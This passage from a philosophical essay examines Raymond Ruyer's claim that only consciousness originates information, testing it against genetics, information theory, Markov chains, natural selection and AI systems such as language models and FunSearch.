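5. Genes carry information about the body in this full sense. Ruyer's opponents supply this premise. Rolston (2006), in *What Is a Gene*, for example, calls genes "cybernetic" because they transmit information over generations.
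6. So a consciousness must be using the genes.

Applying this argument to genes is a reconstruction, because the passages behind the first three premises are about chess players, human readers and machines. But Ruyer does connect human thought with the development of organisms in the 1964 book. He compares two mathematicians who reach the same result with two organisms of the same species that develop alike, and he says that germ cells serve to recall the form of the species.

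Cells make proteins without anything that Ruyer would count as reading. Transfer RNA, a small molecule, has three bases at one end that pair with a triplet in the message, and it carries an amino acid at the other end. The ribosome joins this amino acid to the growing protein and moves to the next triplet. In 1962 François Chapeville, Fritz Lipmann and colleagues showed that ribosomes don't check which amino acid the transfer RNA carries. They attached the amino acid cysteine to its transfer RNA and then chemically turned it into alanine. The ribosomes put alanine where the message coded for cysteine.

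Ruyer could say that this confirms his second premise, since transfer RNA fits the message as a key fits a lock. But his argument would still fail for proteins, because cells would be using a code without a reader. If translation does count as reading, the argument fails because reading needs no consciousness.

Ruyer's appeal to a regress doesn't make his argument work. The machinery that translates a cell's genes is itself a product of genes, which earlier machinery translated, and each egg gets working ribosomes from its mother. This chain goes back in time to the origin of life, which needs its own explanation, but it doesn't require a reader inside every reader.

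Ruyer also thought that tolerance of mistakes distinguishes a reader from a lock. A postman understands "Meurte-et-Moselle", although the name of the French department has an *h*, while a safe won't open if its password is misspelt. But the genetic code tolerates some misspellings too. GGU, GGC, GGA and GGG all stand for the amino acid glycine, so a mistake in the last letter doesn't change the protein. Cells also have enzymes that find and repair mismatched bases in newly copied DNA. What the postman does is more impressive, because he uses his knowledge of France, but tolerance of errors alone is not evidence of understanding.

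### Do genes mean anything?

According to Gagnon, Ruyer accepted that an automatic device can run by itself, but held that it must ultimately come from a consciousness like ours. Two chess programs can play by telephone, for instance, but people wrote them. In a 2000 paper on the concept of information in biology, the British biologist John Maynard Smith put natural selection in the programmer's place. A gene has its present sequence because earlier organisms with that sequence developed in a way that helped them survive and reproduce. On this view, the gene carries information about that outcome, and a harmful mutation is a mistake, even though nobody intended anything.

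Maynard Smith also held that the molecules that switch genes on and off are symbolic, because nothing in their chemistry requires them to affect one gene rather than another. Ruyer had said much the same of inductors, but he took it as a sign of memory, while Maynard Smith explained it by evolution. If Maynard Smith's explanation succeeds, premise 4 is false. Whether selection can also increase information in Shannon's sense is a separate question.

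The philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths and others reject premise 5 instead. They argue that genes carry information only in the sense in which many other causes do. Red-eared slider turtles, for example, become male if their eggs develop at about 26°C and female at about 31°C. If half the nests are cool and half are warm, the temperature of a nest carries 1 bit of information about the sex of the turtles in it, and their genes carry none. Shannon's theory works equally well whether we treat the genes as the message and temperature as a background condition, or the reverse.

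This supports Ruyer's view that genes are not the single plan of a body, but it is also a problem for his alternative, the mnemic theme. Susan Oyama, who helped develop this criticism, objected to the idea that a form must exist somewhere before development produces it. A mnemic theme is such a form, even though Ruyer places it outside space and lets the embryo improvise on it.

Causes also aren't all equal. The philosopher Kenneth Waters replied in 2007 that in bacteria, differences in DNA account for the detailed differences between proteins. Damage to a polymerase may stop protein production, but it won't substitute valine for glutamic acid at one specific place. Ruyer's comparison with a tool leaves out this distinction, since a broken hammer can delay the building of a house, but using a different hammer doesn't change where the windows go.

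Longo and Tendero criticise the popular comparison of the genome to a computer program. A program in the strict sense replaces symbols according to exact rules and gives the same result every time, whatever hardware runs it. Longo and Tendero deny that such a program can explain how an organism develops. They add that the letters of an alphabet mean nothing until somebody voices them, and ask what could act as the voice when a cell uses its DNA. Ruyer might have asked the same question, but Longo and Tendero look for the answer in the methods of physics.

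Gagnon cites Georges Chapouthier's verdict that Ruyer's position was dualist but saved him from the common error of simply ascribing the properties of language to genetic information. This verdict is generous, because although Ruyer refused to treat genes as a language, he readily treated the embryo as one. He called organisms "readable" in 1966, and in the late essay he compared embryogenesis to "a three-dimensional discourse" in which an instructor announces an eye or a pharynx and then forms it.

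### Why would molecules build a cat?

Ruyer's last argument appears in both the 2013 book and the late essay. Reynolds and Roffe present it as an attack on Dawkins's idea of the selfish gene. Ruyer grants that cells might have an interest in organising lungs or a digestive tract, but he asks what interest molecules could have in organising cells, and why they would produce "a splendid supple feline". Reynolds and Roffe take this as a regress argument: anyone who looks for the structure of life in some piece of matter must then explain the structure of that piece.

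This fails as a reply to Dawkins, because Dawkins did not think genes want anything. He used "selfish" as shorthand for a sorting process. A gene that makes cats more supple becomes more common if supple cats catch more mice and raise more kittens.

Ruyer's other objection, that "there is no reason to favor the molecular level", is stronger. Biologists disagree about how far selection acts on genes, cells, organisms or groups. A cancer cell that divides quickly outcompetes its neighbours but may kill the body they all depend on, so what succeeds at one level can fail at another.

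Ruyer himself gives the example of the heart. He points out that single heart cells beat in a dish, but a heartbeat is not the average of their rhythms. He is right, because neighbouring heart cells pass electric current to one another, and the fastest cells of the heart's natural pacemaker set the pace for the rest.

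## What does the book add to Ruyer's case that machines cannot originate information?

In 1954 Ruyer based his case on telephones and computers, which need people to supply their messages. *La Genèse* (1958) extends the argument to the embryo, which has no brain until it builds one. In the book, he also examines how much of nature and culture partly random sequences of events can explain.

### The argument of 1954

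*La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* starts from an admission by Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener accepted that no operation a machine performs on a message can increase the information in it. The philosopher Matthew Segall, writing at footnotes2plato, in *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* (2026), quotes the pages where Ruyer turns this into a "principle of the conservation of information". The argument runs in four steps:

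1. A machine can pass a message on or damage it, but its output never contains more information than its input.
2. If human brains were only machines of this kind, people too could only pass on what they had received.
3. In that case nobody would ever have originated a message, and yet there are messages.
4. So something other than a machine supplies them, and for Ruyer this is consciousness.

Ruyer writes that a telephone receiver can't start talking by itself, and that nobody could send a message by transmitting static and hoping it would turn into speech on the way. He compares this to trying to cross the ocean by hoping that water molecules will keep striking the ship's stern faster than its bow. An information machine "needs human beings to feed it", just as a ship needs fuel.

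Ruyer didn't think that people make messages out of nothing either. The "I" is "not an absolute origin", he wrote, because a speaker starts from a theme and then finds words for it. In a 1952 article that Gagnon quotes, he called invention a restoration of information. The inventor is like someone solving a crossword whose answers the setter already knew. This weakens the fourth step. If inventors recover something that nature already held, they are passing information on too, and its origin lies further back. Ruyer would need a separate argument that people, unlike machines, have access to this source.

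### What a machine can add

Ruyer's first step resembles a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let X be the winner of a race between eight equally matched horses, Y a telegram that names the winner, and Z a note that a clerk makes from the telegram. The clerk didn't see the race, so the note depends on the winner only through the telegram, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. Then

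I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I(X;Y), the *mutual information*, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The telegram gives 3 bits about the winner. If the clerk writes down only whether the horse's number was odd or even, the note gives 1 bit, and no amount of work on the note will recover the other two. The proof is short. One can divide up what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

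I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The second term on the left is what the note adds for someone who has already read the telegram, and it is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

This theorem is narrower than Ruyer's principle because it limits only information about X, and the clerk may know other things. Ruyer observed in 1966 that a reader can restore a sentence whose words have been moderately scrambled. The reader uses a knowledge of French that didn't come with the sentence, much as a spelling corrector uses a stored dictionary.

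The theorem also doesn't account for the work of calculation. The number 8051 fully determines its two prime factors, so a computer that finds them adds no information in Shannon's sense. But most people would still learn something from being told that the factors are 83 and 97.

A machine can even produce new Shannon information. If its random noise source behaves like a fair coin, a thousand tosses give a thousand bits that nobody put in. These bits aren't about anything, so Ruyer's argument has to concern meaning, or at least information *about* something. According to Segall, Ruyer accused cyberneticians of confusing a physical quantity with meaningful order. Ruyer's own argument is open to the same charge, because Wiener's admission concerned a quantity, and a limit on that quantity doesn't show that machines can't originate meaning.

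### A builder without a brain

A cybernetician could also answer the 1954 argument by pointing out that a brain receives information through the senses and that its structure developed before it sent any messages. *La Genèse* tries to block this reply by asking what produced the structure. The embryo takes the place of the speaker at the end of the telephone line, because on Ruyer's view it originates form without a brain, a genetic plan or anyone to feed it information. He would not accept chance as the source of the structure either. Gagnon cites page 47 of the French edition for Ruyer's claim that no amount of random shuffling could produce consciousness in a universe that had none.

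An adult is visibly more complex than an egg, but visible complexity can grow without any new information. A few lines of computer code can print the first million digits of π, which look patternless. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and by that measure the million digits contain little more information than the code does. To show that the embryo originates information, Ruyer would have to establish that the egg and its surroundings contain too little information to produce the adult, and his arguments about genes don't establish this.

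The book defines consciousness as active unity, which also gives Ruyer a general answer to examples of impressive machines. In the passage that Reynolds and Roffe quote, he adds that without a "dynamic effort of unification" behaviour would be a mere collection of movements, which machines could imitate. So a robot might copy every movement of someone tying a shoelace and still lack the effort that makes those movements one action.

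But Ruyer, too, observes embryos only from the outside. He infers their unity from what they do, for instance when a graft adapts to a new site. If adapting is good evidence of unity in an embryo, he needs a reason to reject the same evidence in a machine.

### Regulators and instinct

Chapter 7, on autonomous procedures and regulated behaviour, discusses the kind of adaptation machines can achieve. The standard example in cybernetics was the thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when it is warm enough. Wiener and his colleagues thought this kind of feedback could explain purpose in general.

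Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, summarises a reply that Ruyer made in an unnamed "1958 text". Ruyer argues that there is an ideal beyond the "ideals" of regulators, such as a thermostat's setting. A person sees many possible paths at once and can choose the good one, whereas a regulator only settles into equilibrium. The text is probably not *La Genèse*, because in 2013 Gagnon credited a nearly identical passage to Ruyer's essay "Structure des automates et liberté". That essay's title suggests that it belongs to *Structures et liberté* (1958), a volume of papers from a 1956 congress on the psychology of religion.

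*Deleuze a łańcuchy Markowa* (Kościuszko, 2001) reports that the book attacks a related idea on pages 161–162 of the French edition, namely that hunger or a hormone puts an animal under tension and the animal reacts at random until something relieves it. Ruyer objects that animals built up by such accidents should end up with any behaviour at all, yet each ends up with the behaviour typical of its species. He thinks people who rely on chance alone are secretly relying on providence. He prefers to compare the animal to a decoder, which can restore a damaged text as well as repeat it. In his view, an animal learns by fitting a response it already has to the stimulus, and it finds its way by sensing that some things are worth having.

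Random search is more effective than Ruyer suggests. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own connections at random whenever its needles swung too far, and stopped changing them when the needles settled. Suppose a similar machine has ten switches, each with one right position out of two. If it resets all ten after every failure, it needs 1,024 tries on average. If each switch stays put once it is right, it needs about five rounds. This search requires no providence, but something has to detect when a switch is right. In the homeostat, Ashby set the limits for the needles himself. Ruyer would say that an animal detects success through a sense of value, while a Darwinian would say that it inherited its standards from ancestors that survived.

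### Taxis and fake Latin

Chapter 8, "Open Formations and Markovian Jargon", is about sequences that are neither planned nor wholly random. Ruyer's example is a taxi's day. Nobody can predict where the customers will want to go, but each trip starts where the last one ended. The day has no overall purpose, although each trip has one.

The "jargon" is imitation language, like the fake English that Shannon had made. In *December 11, 1984*, a session of his Paris seminar, Deleuze (1984) explained how to make it, using an example from a book by Ruyer. One sorts three-letter groups that are common in Latin into boxes by their first two letters. A draw from the IB box might give IBU. Its last two letters lead to the BU box, which gives BUS, then the US box gives USC, and so on. With spaces added, the result is "IBUS CENT IPITIA VETIS".

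A chain of two symbols is enough to show the mathematics. Let A and B each be followed by the other nine times in ten, so that a typical stretch reads ABABABBABABA. Each new symbol then carries on average

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

compared with 1 bit for a fair coin and none for perfect alternation. The chain also forgets. Someone who sees one symbol can guess the next with 90 per cent accuracy and the one after that with 82 per cent, but the twentieth with only about 51 per cent. In bits, a symbol gives 0.53 about the next one and 0.32 about the one after. This decline is the data-processing inequality at work, because X → Y → Z is itself a short Markov chain.

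Ruyer focuses on forgetting. In Markov-like behaviour, according to Kościuszko, the end of one phase leads to the next, but no theme connects them all. Ruyer thinks that many instinctive acts have such a theme, and he finds nothing like a Markov chain in the embryo. He gives chance a larger part in the evolution of species, where long periods of stability alternate with rare crises. For instance, cuttlefish came to use luminous bacteria as lights by accident (p. 184).

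Ruyer finds most room for the Markov chain in human history, which he thinks looks more like one than like the philosopher Hegel's rational unfolding of an idea (p. 180). But he sets limits even there, because inventions multiply one another instead of simply following one after another. The car needed metallurgy, an electrical industry, oil, rubber and organised road traffic. A seventeenth-century engineer could not have built one, while engineers of the late nineteenth century had only the last combinations to make (p. 182). Economic life doesn't fit either, because traders try to anticipate prices instead of simply following yesterday's trend.

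These limits depend on too narrow an idea of a Markov chain. The next step in a chain depends only on the present state, but that state can include as much as one likes, such as whether the world has steel, rubber and petrol, or what traders expect. A taxi driver could record every trip in a notebook and plan the whole day around it, and the day would still be a Markov chain if the notebook counted as part of the state. Likewise, an embryo's development could be both orderly and Markovian if the condition and position of its cells record enough of what has happened. Ruyer has to deny that the embryo's present physical state holds enough, and the orderliness of development doesn't show that it holds too little.

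Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari used the chapter for the opposite purpose. In *L'Anti-Œdipe* (1972), they describe the code of the unconscious as closer to a jargon than to a language. Kościuszko shows that Deleuze found Markov chains throughout nature and culture, whereas Ruyer had confined them to a part. In the 1984 seminar, Deleuze extended them to the origin of life, where a chance fluctuation usually disappears, but one that lasts becomes the starting point for the next.

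Deleuze also borrowed an example from the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. Termites drop pellets of earth marked with a hormone that attracts other termites. If several pellets happen to land close together, the smell draws more termites, and a pillar rises. The next pillar stands about as far away as the smell carries. For Ruyer, only jargon is left when there is no theme, but here a half-random process builds something regular without one. The smell of the earlier pellets serves as the notebook. Deleuze claimed this only for the start of a mound.

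### Can selection originate information?

Chance alone produces bits that aren't about anything, but selection can turn them into information about the environment. Suppose a pond holds equal numbers of eight strains of a bacterium, each immune to a different one of eight equally likely viruses. One virus arrives and leaves only the strain immune to it. A bacterium taken from the pond beforehand gives no clue to which virus will come, but a biologist who identifies the surviving strain can work out which one came. The survivors therefore carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits about their environment. This doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because the information came from the virus. But it didn't come from a mind, so the fourth step of Ruyer's argument fails for information of this kind.

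Ruyer answers, as Gagnon presents him, that selection eliminates the badly adapted and doesn't invent forms. This is true of a single round, since all eight strains were already there. But if the survivors mutate into eight new variants and the process repeats, ten rounds yield 30 bits, enough to single out one possibility in about a billion, although only eighty variants ever existed. This works only if every step is useful in itself, so Ruyer's objection still has force where the intermediate steps would be useless.

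Segall defends Ruyer differently, arguing that selection can sort only among variants that already strive. An experiment from 1967 counts against this. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA from a virus in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube. The molecules that the enzyme copied fastest took over, and after 74 transfers the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The RNA had become simpler, so the experiment doesn't show selection inventing a new form. But selection did work, and there is no reason to think the molecules were striving unless one already believes, with Ruyer, that molecules have an inner life.

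The second edition of the cybernetics book, which La Deleuziana's *Bibliografia di e su Raymond Ruyer* (2025) dates to the same year, contains a new dialogue on the point. In Gagnon's summary, Ruyer complains that cyberneticians regard a living thing as explained once they can name a random process that might have assembled it, but leave out how the *ébauche* gets its structure. The word means a rough sketch, and French embryologists also use it for the first rudiment of an organ, so Ruyer is bringing the 1958 book's subject, the embryo, into his argument about machines.

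Ruyer also cut some passages from the first edition. The Swiss philosopher François Bonsack had attacked that edition in a 1961 book and again in a 1965 volume on the concept of information, rejecting the idea that information needs a consciousness at each end. Gagnon partly agrees with Bonsack. He argues that if only people could originate information, the world could not keep its own order without them, which fits badly with Ruyer's belief that every organism is conscious of its own form. *La Genèse* had already extended the source of information beyond humans.

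Counting all organisms as sources of information is still not enough to support Ruyer's case. Layers of Antarctic ice recorded past temperatures long before anyone drilled into them. Ruyer could reply that the ice holds no information until somebody reads it. But an automatic weather station can take temperature readings from its surroundings and use them to send out a storm warning, without anyone supplying the information as a speaker does for a telephone.

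### Learning machines

The English translation of Ruyer's cybernetics book came out in 2024 with an introduction by the philosopher Ashley Woodward. Gagnon reports that Woodward presents Ruyer as rejecting information without an informer and compares a machine that originates information to a perpetual-motion machine. Woodward applies this view to deep learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit many examples, but concedes that some of Ruyer's arguments have dated.

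Segall goes further and calls a large language model "a magnificent relay", which can produce new patterns but takes all its meaning from the people who wrote its training text. As evidence he cites Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. The data-processing inequality explains why. The second model learns about human writing only through the first model's output, so it can lose information about that writing but not gain any.

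Many image generators now do what Ruyer presented as absurd, starting from random static and refining it step by step into a picture. He could fairly answer that people supplied the information, since the generators learned what pictures look like from existing ones.

A result in mathematics is harder for Segall to accommodate. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features, each in one of three versions, and players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in every feature. The largest collection with no such trio has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known trio-free collection had 496 until 2023, when Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one with 512. Their system, FunSearch, had a language model write short programs for building collections. A separate program ran them, checked for trios,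 counted the cards and returned the best programs to the model to improve on. AI systems have since proved much harder results, but it is easy to see where the new information came from in FunSearch.

Nobody had written the 512-card collection into the training text, because nobody knew of it. The model was also working from its own earlier output, yet the programs got better because of the checking program, which played much the same role as the virus in the pond. Segall objects that a language model's fixed internal settings evaluate nothing. That may be so, but the system as a whole did evaluate, if only by counting.

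People still chose FunSearch's problem and wrote the checking program. Gagnon distinguishes whether machines can begin a search for knowledge from whether they can help people search through more data than anyone could inspect. FunSearch clearly did the second. Ruyer would have welcomed that help, because he thought the brain too weak for the mass of information that printing had accumulated in libraries and hoped that machines would relieve it as engines had relieved muscles.
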